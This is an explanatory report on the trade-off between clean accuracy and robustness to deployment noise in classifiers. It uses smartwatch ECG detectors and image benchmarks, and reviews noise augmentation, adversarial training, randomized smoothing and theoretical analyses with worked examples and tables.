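# The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in classifiers that meet noise in use

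## What clean accuracy, robustness and deployment noise mean

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or heart recordings, into categories. Developers usually judge it by its clean accuracy, which is how often it is right on test inputs without added noise. In use, inputs are often worse because the wearer of a sensor moves, an electrode loses contact with the skin, or snow falls in front of a camera. Such disturbance is deployment noise, and a robust classifier stays accurate despite it. Developers can train for robustness, but the resulting model is often somewhat less accurate on clean inputs than a model trained in the ordinary way. Researchers call this the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much clean accuracy is lost, how much robustness is gained, and how often noise occurs in use.

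### One detector, four scores

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard hospital ECG records twelve leads, or electrical views of the heart, while the patient lies still. A smartwatch typically records one lead, from someone who may be moving. Suppose a developer wants a watch to detect left ventricular systolic dysfunction, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts too weakly. Large collections of watch recordings with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce, so the developer takes hospital ECGs, keeps only the lead that a watch would record, and trains on that. The 2026 review *From wrist to heart* describes the same approach for a classifier of heart rhythms, which its developers built from more than 3 million hospital ECGs and then tested on 24,808 recordings from a handheld device.

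For *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography* (2023), Khunte, Sangha and colleagues trained two detectors of this kind, one with artificial noise mixed into its training data. They tested both on hospital ECGs with and without noise from a portable recorder. Their main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

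| AUROC | Clean input | Noisy input |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Robust model | 0.90 | 0.87 |

A fair comparison of a standard and a robust model needs all four cells. The clean accuracy drop, c, is the standard model's score minus the robust model's in the clean column. The noise gain, g, is the robust model's score minus the standard model's in the noisy column. In this case c is zero to two decimals and g is 0.15. The difference along a row is one model's loss under noise. It is a poorer guide, since a weak model may lose little only because it has little to lose (the floor effect).

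Single scores from real devices are harder to interpret. The review *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening* reports that another hospital model, adapted to the Apple Watch, reached an AUROC of 0.88 for the same condition. This score is encouraging, but it is not enough to calculate c or g. Work on the noise-adapted approach has moved on to a wider range of heart diseases, as in *Development and multinational validation of an ensemble deep learning algorithm* (2025), which starts from 266,740 ECGs from the same hospital.

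Plain accuracy can make a medical classifier look better than it is. If 5% of patients are ill, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. Medical studies therefore often report sensitivity, the share of ill people whom the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged people who are ill), so it is high only when both are high. Sensitivity, specificity and F1 depend on the threshold at which the classifier flags someone, but AUROC does not. Studies use the same scores for classifiers of the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, which doctors use to follow sleep or find seizures.

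### Random noise and worst-case changes

Khunte and colleagues list the usual sources of noise in wearable ECGs: poor contact between electrode and skin, movement, muscle contraction and outside electrical interference. Unlike these disturbances, an adversarial perturbation is designed to fool a particular model. Someone with access to the classifier, or to a similar one, computes the small change to an input that most increases the classifier's error. In an image, that change may be too slight for a person to notice.

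Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two apart formally. Write f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its true class. Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y. Corruption robustness averages the same probability over a set of disturbances t:

average over t of P[f(t(x)) = y]

Ideally each disturbance's weight reflects how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness measures the worst case instead of the average. It is the share of inputs the classifier still gets right when each receives the most harmful change δ below some small size b.

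Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure the average case. This test set applies 15 kinds of disturbance (noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as compression), each at five strengths, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 categories. The usual score is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. For each kind of disturbance, the sum of a model's error rates over the five strengths is divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network. The score is the mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, so on average its error rate was about three quarters of AlexNet's.

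A model can be robust to ordinary noise but not to deliberate attacks, or the reverse. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points to earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Siedel, Vock and colleagues write in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* that, in practice, training for one kind of robustness brings only limited or selective improvement in the other. Still, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against attacks made predictions considerably steadier under ordinary disturbances, even though attackers had since got around it. A result about attacks is therefore some evidence, though rather weak, of how a model will handle noise from a loose electrode.

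Robustness has another ambiguity. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates accuracy under noise from stability, which is how often a model gives the same answer with and without noise. A program that calls every patient healthy is perfectly stable and useless. For the simplest two-class case Liu relates the two. If A is clean accuracy and S is stability, and noise flips right and wrong answers equally often, then

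accuracy under noise = A·S + (1 − A)·(1 − S)

With A = 0.9 and S = 0.8, this gives 0.74. The second term counts errors that noise happens to correct. Liu warns that authors often confuse these measures and then seem to disagree when they don't. Below, robustness means accuracy under noise unless a study measures something else.

Liu also distinguishes disturbances that change the true class from those that do not. Noise on an ECG is of the second kind, since a shaking wrist does not alter the patient's heart, although enough noise can hide the signs of the true class. Wrong labels, such as a mistaken diagnosis attached to a good recording, are a separate problem outside the scope of this report.

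Clinical data are never perfectly clean. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, had a technical expert review 21,837 hospital ECGs and mark faults in the signal. About 77% of the records had no marks. The expert noted static noise in 14.9%, a drifting baseline in 7.4% and bursts of noise in 2.8%. "Clean" in a study of medical recordings therefore usually means "without added noise", and c is the accuracy lost on recordings of ordinary hospital quality. The training data for a standard model also contain some noise, which probably makes the model a little more robust than its name suggests.

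Studies state the strength of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Some give the plain ratio and others give decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power ratio. Equal power is 0 dB, a signal with ten times the power of the noise is 10 dB, and a power ratio of 0.5 is about −3 dB. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so an amplitude ratio of 0.5 is about −6 dB. The noisy column of the ECG table is for an SNR of 0.5, which Khunte and colleagues describe as twice as much noise as signal, without saying whether they mean power or amplitude. It could therefore be about −3 dB or about −6 dB.

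### Three ways to train for robustness

Noise-augmented training changes only the data. The developer adds random noise to copies of the training inputs, keeps their labels and trains as usual. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse, and with augmentation the target becomes

minimize over θ: average of L(θ, x + noise, y)

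The robust ECG detector was made this way. The method takes little compute and works with any model. But the developer has to choose the kind and strength of the noise in advance, and the benefit may not extend to other noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite early experiments in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to others.

Adversarial training uses the most harmful change in place of a random one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two levels:

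minimize over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as all those that shift no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attack. To approximate it, the algorithm starts from a random point near the image, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pulls the result back into S if it has left, and repeats. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The method is slow because each training step contains several attack steps. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images alone, because the boundary it must draw between classes is more complicated.

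Randomized smoothing adds noise on purpose when the classifier is in use, as well as in training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, train a base classifier with noise augmentation, then run it on many noisy copies of each new input and return the most frequent answer. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with a spread σ that the developer picks. In exchange comes a guarantee. If the base classifier gives the top answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no change to the input smaller than

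R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. For scale, a change of size 1.0 could alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness steps out of 255 each.

More noise gives a larger radius but lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of clean images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Its base network was a ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% in the tests of Hendrycks and Dietterich, so smoothing lowers clean accuracy by roughly 9 to 32 points. Cohen and colleagues used a sample of 500 images, and the comparison is only approximate. The repeated runs also take time, and the procedure abstains when no answer leads clearly. It abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies per image and 1% of the time with 10,000.

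Researchers have since extended smoothing to other threats, such as tampering with the training data, and have tuned σ separately for each input. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) explains theoretically how a smoothed combination of classifiers can have a larger guaranteed radius and better accuracy on new data. The accuracy losses seen in 2019 are therefore not necessarily inherent to smoothing.

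### The break-even share

Suppose a share q of the inputs on site is noisy and the rest are clean. Replacing the standard model with the robust one gains g on the noisy share and loses c on the clean share. The robust model is right more often overall when

q·g > (1 − q)·c

and solving for q gives the break-even share

q* = c / (c + g)

If the robust model is 2 points less accurate on clean inputs (c) and 18 points more accurate on noisy ones (g), q* is 2/20, or 10%. On 900 clean and 100 noisy inputs, it makes 18 more errors on the clean ones and 18 fewer on the noisy ones, so the two models make the same number of errors overall. If c is zero or negative and g is positive, the robust model makes fewer errors whenever there is any noise. If g is negative and c is positive, it always makes more.

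The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. This is rarely true in medicine, where missing a failing heart is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If c and g instead stand for differences in the total harm from errors, the algebra stays the same. AUROC does not count right and wrong answers, so the figures in the ECG table cannot be used directly in the formula.

A more troublesome assumption is that the noise in the test resembles the noise on site. Siedel and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random shifts of every pixel value up to a set maximum, and tested each model at several noise strengths. The table compares their standard model with one trained on shifts of up to 27 steps out of 255. They score 91.7% and 86.1% on clean images, so c is 5.6 points throughout. The last two columns are calculated from the unrounded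 figures.

| Largest shift in the test | Standard model | Robust model | Noise gain g | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 89.2% | 86.3% | −2.9 | none |
| 13 steps | 84.1% | 86.7% | 2.7 | 68% |
| 18 steps | 76.7% | 87.3% | 10.6 | 35% |
| 27 steps | 59.3% | 88.2% | 28.9 | 16% |

A developer who tested only at 27 steps would conclude that the robust model is the better choice once a sixth of the images are noisy. If the noise on site reached only 13 steps, two thirds of the images would have to be noisy before the robust model was better, and at 8 steps the standard model would be better however common the noise. The break-even share depends on the pair of models and the particular noise, so it is a poor guide to other models or other noise.

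The strength of the training noise matters too. When Siedel and colleagues trained a model with shifts of up to 18 steps, it matched the model above at 27 steps (88.3%) and scored 88.6% on clean images, which lowers the break-even share to about 9%. Someone has to measure q where the classifier is used. Khunte and colleagues cite a smartwatch screening study for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, that disqualified 22% of its patients because the signal was too poor. Because that figure is the share of patients with unusable signals, it is at best a rough hint of how many recordings would be noisy but readable.

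## Theory of worst-case perturbations: when robustness must cost accuracy

The loss of clean accuracy, c, may be inherent in the classification problem, in which case no future method can remove it. Or it may come from too little data or imperfect training. Theorists have mostly studied this question for adversarial perturbations, because a worst case is easier to define than the noise from a loose electrode. Each of their arguments depends on an assumption about the data, and noisy heart recordings satisfy some of these assumptions much better than others.

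### A problem in which no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a small problem in which the cost is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

strong feature = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

each weak feature = ηy + random noise with standard deviation 1

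With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right class 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but averaging the weak features cancels most of their noise. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An attack that changes every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 is far too small to flip the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

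One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that it cannot. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has, against this attacker,

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

On 5% of inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class while the weak features together point to the right one. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of all inputs must classify at least four fifths of these conflicting inputs correctly, which means following the weak features. The attacker creates the same kind of conflict on the other 95% of inputs, but there the strong feature is right. Because these inputs are indistinguishable from the first group, the classifier still follows the weak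 features at least four fifths of the time and is wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

The robust choice is to use the strong feature alone, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Compared with averaging the weak features, it loses about 5 points of accuracy on clean inputs (c) and gains about 95 on attacked ones (g), so it breaks even when about 5% of inputs are attacked. More data would not remove the trade-off, because the theorem holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the probabilities.

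The theorem's assumption of many weak features is plausible for an ECG, where many small features may together reveal a weak heart better than any single obvious sign. But the theorem also depends on an attacker who pushes all the weak features against the true label at once. The disturbance from a loose electrode does not depend on the diagnosis, and independent random noise would largely cancel when the features are averaged. The theorem therefore does not imply that an ECG model trained on noise must lose clean accuracy.

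### Robust and nonrobust features

The example has had wider influence because it distinguishes robust features, which survive small changes, from nonrobust features, which predict the class well but which small changes can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary image collections contain many nonrobust features. In one experiment, they altered images with an attack and labelled each with the class the attack aimed for. The labels looked wrong to people and matched only the nonrobust features, yet networks trained on these images could still classify ordinary photographs. In another experiment, they built a training set that kept only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a model with some resistance to attacks.

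On this account, part of a standard model's clean accuracy comes from features that robustly trained models learn to ignore. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern with simple linear classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. As they let the classifier use pixels less and less correlated with the label, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

Others dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if the features were as useful as natural image features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use nonrobust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one trained model. Removing such a bug need not reduce clean accuracy.

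*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many nonrobust features are small but highly predictive parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This explanation seems to fit ECGs best. A slight deflection within a heartbeat can be a real sign of disease yet small enough for muscle noise to hide. A model that learns to rely less on such deflections would probably lose some accuracy on clean recordings.

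### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. An attacker can push these inputs across the boundary.

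The equation holds for every classifier, but a trade-off arises only when changing the boundary lowers one part of the error and raises the other. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case, in which inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attack can push every input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, so its error is 50% with or without an attack, which is the lowest robust error possible in this example.

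Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

minimize over f: average of [ φ(f(x)·y) + maximum over x′ near x of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

Here f(x) is a score whose sign is the predicted class, and φ is a penalty that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs. The term with x′ penalises giving different answers to an input and its neighbours, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The developer sets the balance between the two terms through 1/λ. The table shows the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to about 8 brightness steps out of 255.

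| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the setting rises, each added point of robustness requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2, so overall accuracy improves if an attacker has altered more than 19% of the images. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0, so overall accuracy improves only if more than 47% of the images are altered. On MNIST, the same range of settings lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues think this is because digits are easier to classify.

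Splitting robust error into clean error and boundary error requires only a limit on the size of the disturbance, so the split also applies to heart recordings. But boundary error counts every recording whose classification the most harmful disturbance within that limit could change. Most random disturbances of the same size point in other directions, so boundary error will usually overstate the errors that ordinary noise causes.

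### Are real classes far enough apart?

In the striped example the classes touch everywhere. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether real image classes also touch. They searched four image collections for the most similar training images from different classes, measuring the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

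| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the gap is at least three times the attack size.

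Yang and colleagues then prove that a gap of 2r between classes is enough for perfect accuracy under any attack of size less than r. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An attacked input has moved by less than r, so it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this, because their classes overlap. Their strong feature is sometimes wrong, and their weak features are normally distributed, so either class can produce any value of them.

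The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but it gives no practical way to find one. It relies on comparing each input with every possible member of each class, and a developer has only a sample. Unseen images may also be closer together than those in the collection. Networks trained for robustness still lose accuracy, and Yang and colleagues trace this to poor generalization, meaning a large drop in accuracy from the training images to new ones. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network scored 99.8% on clean training images and 83.5% on clean test images, while a standard network scored 100% and 93.8%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the 83.5% to 85.2%, but most of the gap remained.

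Heart recordings probably fail the separation assumption. Doctors define left ventricular systolic dysfunction by a cut-off in the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. That share varies continuously, so two patients on either side of the cut-off can have nearly identical ECGs. The noise is also much larger than in the image tests. If noise has twice the power of the signal, as in one reading of the test by Khunte and colleagues, it moves a recording about as far as the typical distance between two unrelated recordings. The theorem covers only shifts of less than half the smallest distance between recordings of different classes. Some rhythm disorders are probably easier to separate than ventricular dysfunction, but researchers would need to measure the gap before assuming it is wide.

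Siedel and colleagues turned class separation into a test of robustness to random noise. They set the largest noise at half the smallest distance between classes, which for CIFAR-10 is the 27 brightness steps used above. At that strength some classifier could in principle still get every image right, so they call any loss avoidable. Their score is

(accuracy at that noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

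The standard model scored −35%, and the model trained at the same noise strength scored +2.5%. A score can be positive because wrongly classified images tend to lie near the decision boundary, where noise often moves them to the correct side. But the model with the highest score (+2.7%) also had the lowest clean accuracy (82.0%).

They also found cases where training with noise did not reduce clean accuracy. On a simple set of points in two dimensions, the right amount of noise cut the clean error from 0.47% to 0.22%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 91.7% without training noise and 91.9% with very slight noise, a difference too small for 20 training runs to confirm. Class separation sets a theoretical limit on the noise, but the best amount for training was almost twice that limit for the two-dimensional points and about a tenth of it for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The measured separation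 between classes is some evidence that robustness need not reduce accuracy on these images, but it is a poor guide to how much noise to use in training.

### When the training data run short

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, assume the most favourable case: one rule is exactly right on both clean and disturbed inputs, the model is flexible enough to represent it, and every training label is correct. Even then, making the model more robust can lower its accuracy on clean inputs.

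Their simplest example predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose the correct output equals feature A, and feature B is irrelevant, so the true weights are 1 and 0. The original training data contain no information about A or B. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, which are 0 and 0. Now add one correct training example in which A and B are both 1 and the output is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. The weight on A has improved, but the weight on B has become worse. If A and B vary independently around zero, the average squared errors are

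before: variance of A

after: (variance of A + variance of B)/4

When B has more than three times the variance of A, the extra example makes predictions worse. If A has variance 1 and B has variance 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. This happens because, when several sets of weights fit the data, the learner selects the smallest, regardless of what matters in the inputs it will later receive. The problem disappears when there is enough data to determine every weight.

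On Raghunathan and colleagues' account, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training should shrink as the training set grows, and it did in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and fell behind standard training only as they added more. Both could be right, because in work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, the gap under weak attacks first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. The gap persists even with unlimited data if attacks are strong enough to change the true answer.

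Unlabelled data can partly make up for a shortage of labelled data. In robust self-training, a standard model labels a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and the developer then trains a robust model on these together with the original data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear prediction, this method gives robustness without reducing clean accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they added 500,000 unlabelled images.

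| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 3.4, or to 4.6 in a fairer comparison where the standard model also gets the unlabelled images. Lack of data therefore explains a good part of the loss in this experiment, but perhaps not all of it. By contrast, training on small random rotations and shifts of the image raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%, even without extra data.

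Of the arguments so far, this one applies best to noise-augmented training on ECGs, because the analysis covers random additions to the training data as well as attacks. But it assumes that a disturbed input is as informative about the label as the original. Mild noise roughly meets this condition, but strong noise hides signs of the diagnosis. The remedy also looks practical, since hospitals hold millions of ECGs, many without the confirmed diagnosis that a developer needs.

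### Overlapping classes, flexible models and rare diseases

Recent theory has mostly tried to work out which of these cases is typical. The trade-off remains a problem in practice. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes it as hard to handle and cites Tsipras and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues to explain it.

Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, drops the invented distributions and proves a bound for classifiers in general:

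natural error + robust error ≥ share of inputs within ε of a decision boundary

Robustness must reduce accuracy if every classifier with good clean accuracy has many inputs close to its boundaries, but this bound allows both if even one such classifier keeps its boundaries clear of the data. Bahmani adds a separate limit for labels that the input does not fully determine. This limit matters for ECGs, where two patients with the same recording can have different diagnoses, but it would apply even if the recordings had no noise.

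Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study the case that Yang and colleagues exclude, in which one class passes gradually into another. Their proof uses small islands, regions where the more likely class differs from that of the surroundings. A classifier can erase an island, which causes some clean errors there, or keep it, which leaves inputs near its edges open to attack. In one simple version, leaving out constants, erasing an island of width h adds an error of h², and keeping it adds ε. With h = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, erasing adds 0.01 and keeping adds 0.03, so the robust classifier erases the island while the most accurate clean classifier keeps it. In the worst case, such losses remain even when the exact probabilities are known. Heart recordings fit the assumption of gradual change rather well. However, the analysis still assumes a worst-case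 attacker, and by an earlier result that Zhang, Peng and Yang cite, the added error shrinks much faster for small random disturbances.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They show that when a classifier's boundary can take any shape, the best robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the best clean one if the clean boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. They present the earlier impossibility results as limits of simple, linear classifiers, but the main theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume that inputs vary continuously, while the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' example takes only two values. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) also links robustness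 to flexibility, with a proof that stable classifiers need far more parameters than fitting the data requires.

It is doubtful that this result offers much reassurance for an ECG. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of input values, and a ten-second recording from one lead has 5,000 of them at 500 samples a second. The version for finite data would also need on the order of 10¹⁵ examples or more, even with only 10 input values and ε = 0.1.

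Rare diseases create a cost of their own. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the best standard and best robust classifiers for two bell-shaped classes of equal spread. If the classes are equally common, the two classifiers are identical and c is zero. If one class is rare, the robust classifier demands stronger evidence before choosing it. Suppose 5% of patients are ill, a test value averages 2 in the ill and −2 in the healthy with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift it by 1. The standard classifier flags values above 0.74 and the robust one values above 1.47. The formulas then give these results:

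| | Clean accuracy | Clean sensitivity | Accuracy under attack | Sensitivity under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.2% | 90% | 94.1% | 60% |
| Robust | 98.5% | 70% | 96.0% | 32% |

The robust classifier is only 0.7 points less accurate than the standard classifier on clean inputs, but it misses three times as many ill patients. It also misses more of them under attack, where it is more accurate only because it raises fewer false alarms. Developers can correct for this by counting a missed illness as a worse error than a false alarm.

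Even with equally common classes, a cost can appear if some features are steadier than others. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy in this setting with unlimited data. For independent features, the best weight on a feature whose class averages are m and −m and whose variance is v is

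clean inputs: m/v

inputs under attack: m/(v + τ)

where τ grows with the strength of the attack. If all variances are equal, the weights keep the same proportions and nothing is lost. Otherwise the clean rule leans on small, steady features that the robust rule has to discount. Take one feature with m = 1 and v = 1, another with m = 0.2 and v = 0.01, and an attack of total size 0.4. The clean rule is right on 98.7% of clean inputs and 9% under attack, and the robust rule on 86.7% and 74.3%. An ECG very likely mixes large, variable features with small, steady ones. In this case the attacker is not even essential, because the robust weights are also the best ones under random noise of variance τ.

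## Theory of random noise: why the kind of noise matters

Random noise, such as that from a loose electrode, can force a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness even though no attacker chooses its direction, because it may spoil the features on which an accurate classifier relies most. How much clean accuracy a classifier must give up for robustness then depends on where in the input the noise falls. A problem with two features shows this simply, since a single formula gives the accuracy of every linear classifier in it.

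### Two features, one of them noisy

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, features A and B are independent and normally distributed with mean y, A with variance 0.25 and B with variance 1. In an ECG, A might stand for the small, steady features that muscle noise hides, and B for the larger, more variable ones that remain visible.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the sum. With weights wA and wB and variances vA and vB,

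accuracy = Φ((wA + wB) / √(wA²·vA + wB²·vB))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The fraction is the average score for the class y = +1 divided by the standard deviation of that score. Such formulas are common for bell-shaped data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) applies one to training data in which an attacker has planted hidden triggers, and *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) applies one to data with several subgroups.

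As in Kumano's example, the best weight on each feature is its mean divided by its variance, which gives 4 and 1 for clean data. If conditions in use add noise of variance 4 to A, its variance rises to 4.25 and the best weights become 1/4.25 and 1, a ratio of 4 to 17.

| Weights on A and B | Clean input | Noise on A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (4 and 1) | 98.7% | 72.6% |
| Robust (4 and 17) | 89.0% | 86.7% |

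The robust classifier loses 9.7 points of accuracy on clean inputs (c) and gains 14.0 on noisy ones (g), so it is right more often overall only if more than about 41% of inputs are noisy. More training data would not change these figures, because each classifier already has the best weights for its own conditions. Clean accuracy drops because feature A is better on clean inputs and feature B is better on noisy ones, and a single pair of fixed weights cannot favour both.

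### The same amount of noise in other places

The next table keeps the total noise variance at 4 but distributes it differently. In each row the developer knows where the noise will fall and fits the robust weights to it.

| Where the noise falls | Best weights on A and B | Clean cost c | Noise gain g | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 4 and 17 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 41% |
| Equally on both | 4 and 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 37% |
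| In proportion to existing variance | 4 and 1 | 0 | 0 | no difference |
| All on B | 20 and 1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 17% |

In the proportional case, the noise adds 0.8 to the variance of A and 3.2 to that of B. The variances become 1.05 and 4.2, which is the same ratio as before, so the best weights do not change. Accuracy still falls from 98.7% to 86.2% under the noise, but noise-augmented training would produce the same classifier as ordinary training. A large drop in accuracy under noise therefore does not mean that a more robust linear classifier exists.

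The table also assumes that the developer has guessed the noise correctly. If the developer prepares for noise on A and it falls on B instead, the robust weights score only 70.9%, while the standard weights score 95.2%. Even on noisy inputs, the robust weights do worse than the standard ones unless at least 63% of those inputs have their noise on A.

Liu calls two kinds of noise incompatible when training that raises accuracy under one lowers it under the other. Noise on A and noise on B are incompatible in this sense for the weights above. Liu also describes a kind of noise that never causes a trade-off. Depolarisation, a term from quantum computing, mixes an input with a state that carries no information. With two equally common classes and a mixing share p,

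accuracy under noise = (1 − p)·A + p/2

where A now stands for clean accuracy. With p = 0.2, a classifier that is 95% accurate on clean inputs scores 86%, and one that is 90% accurate scores 82%. Whichever model is better on clean inputs stays better under this noise. An electrode that falls off completely in a fifth of recordings would have much the same effect, because no training can recover a signal that is not there.

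Image classifiers show a similar mismatch. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, varying its standard deviation up to 0.4. They compared this network with a standard one on the ImageNet-C corruptions, averaging results over the five severity levels.

| Accuracy | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Changed contrast |
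|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.9% | 40.3% | 60.0% | 45.2% |
| Noise-trained network | 74.2% | 67.5% | 54.0% | 39.0% |

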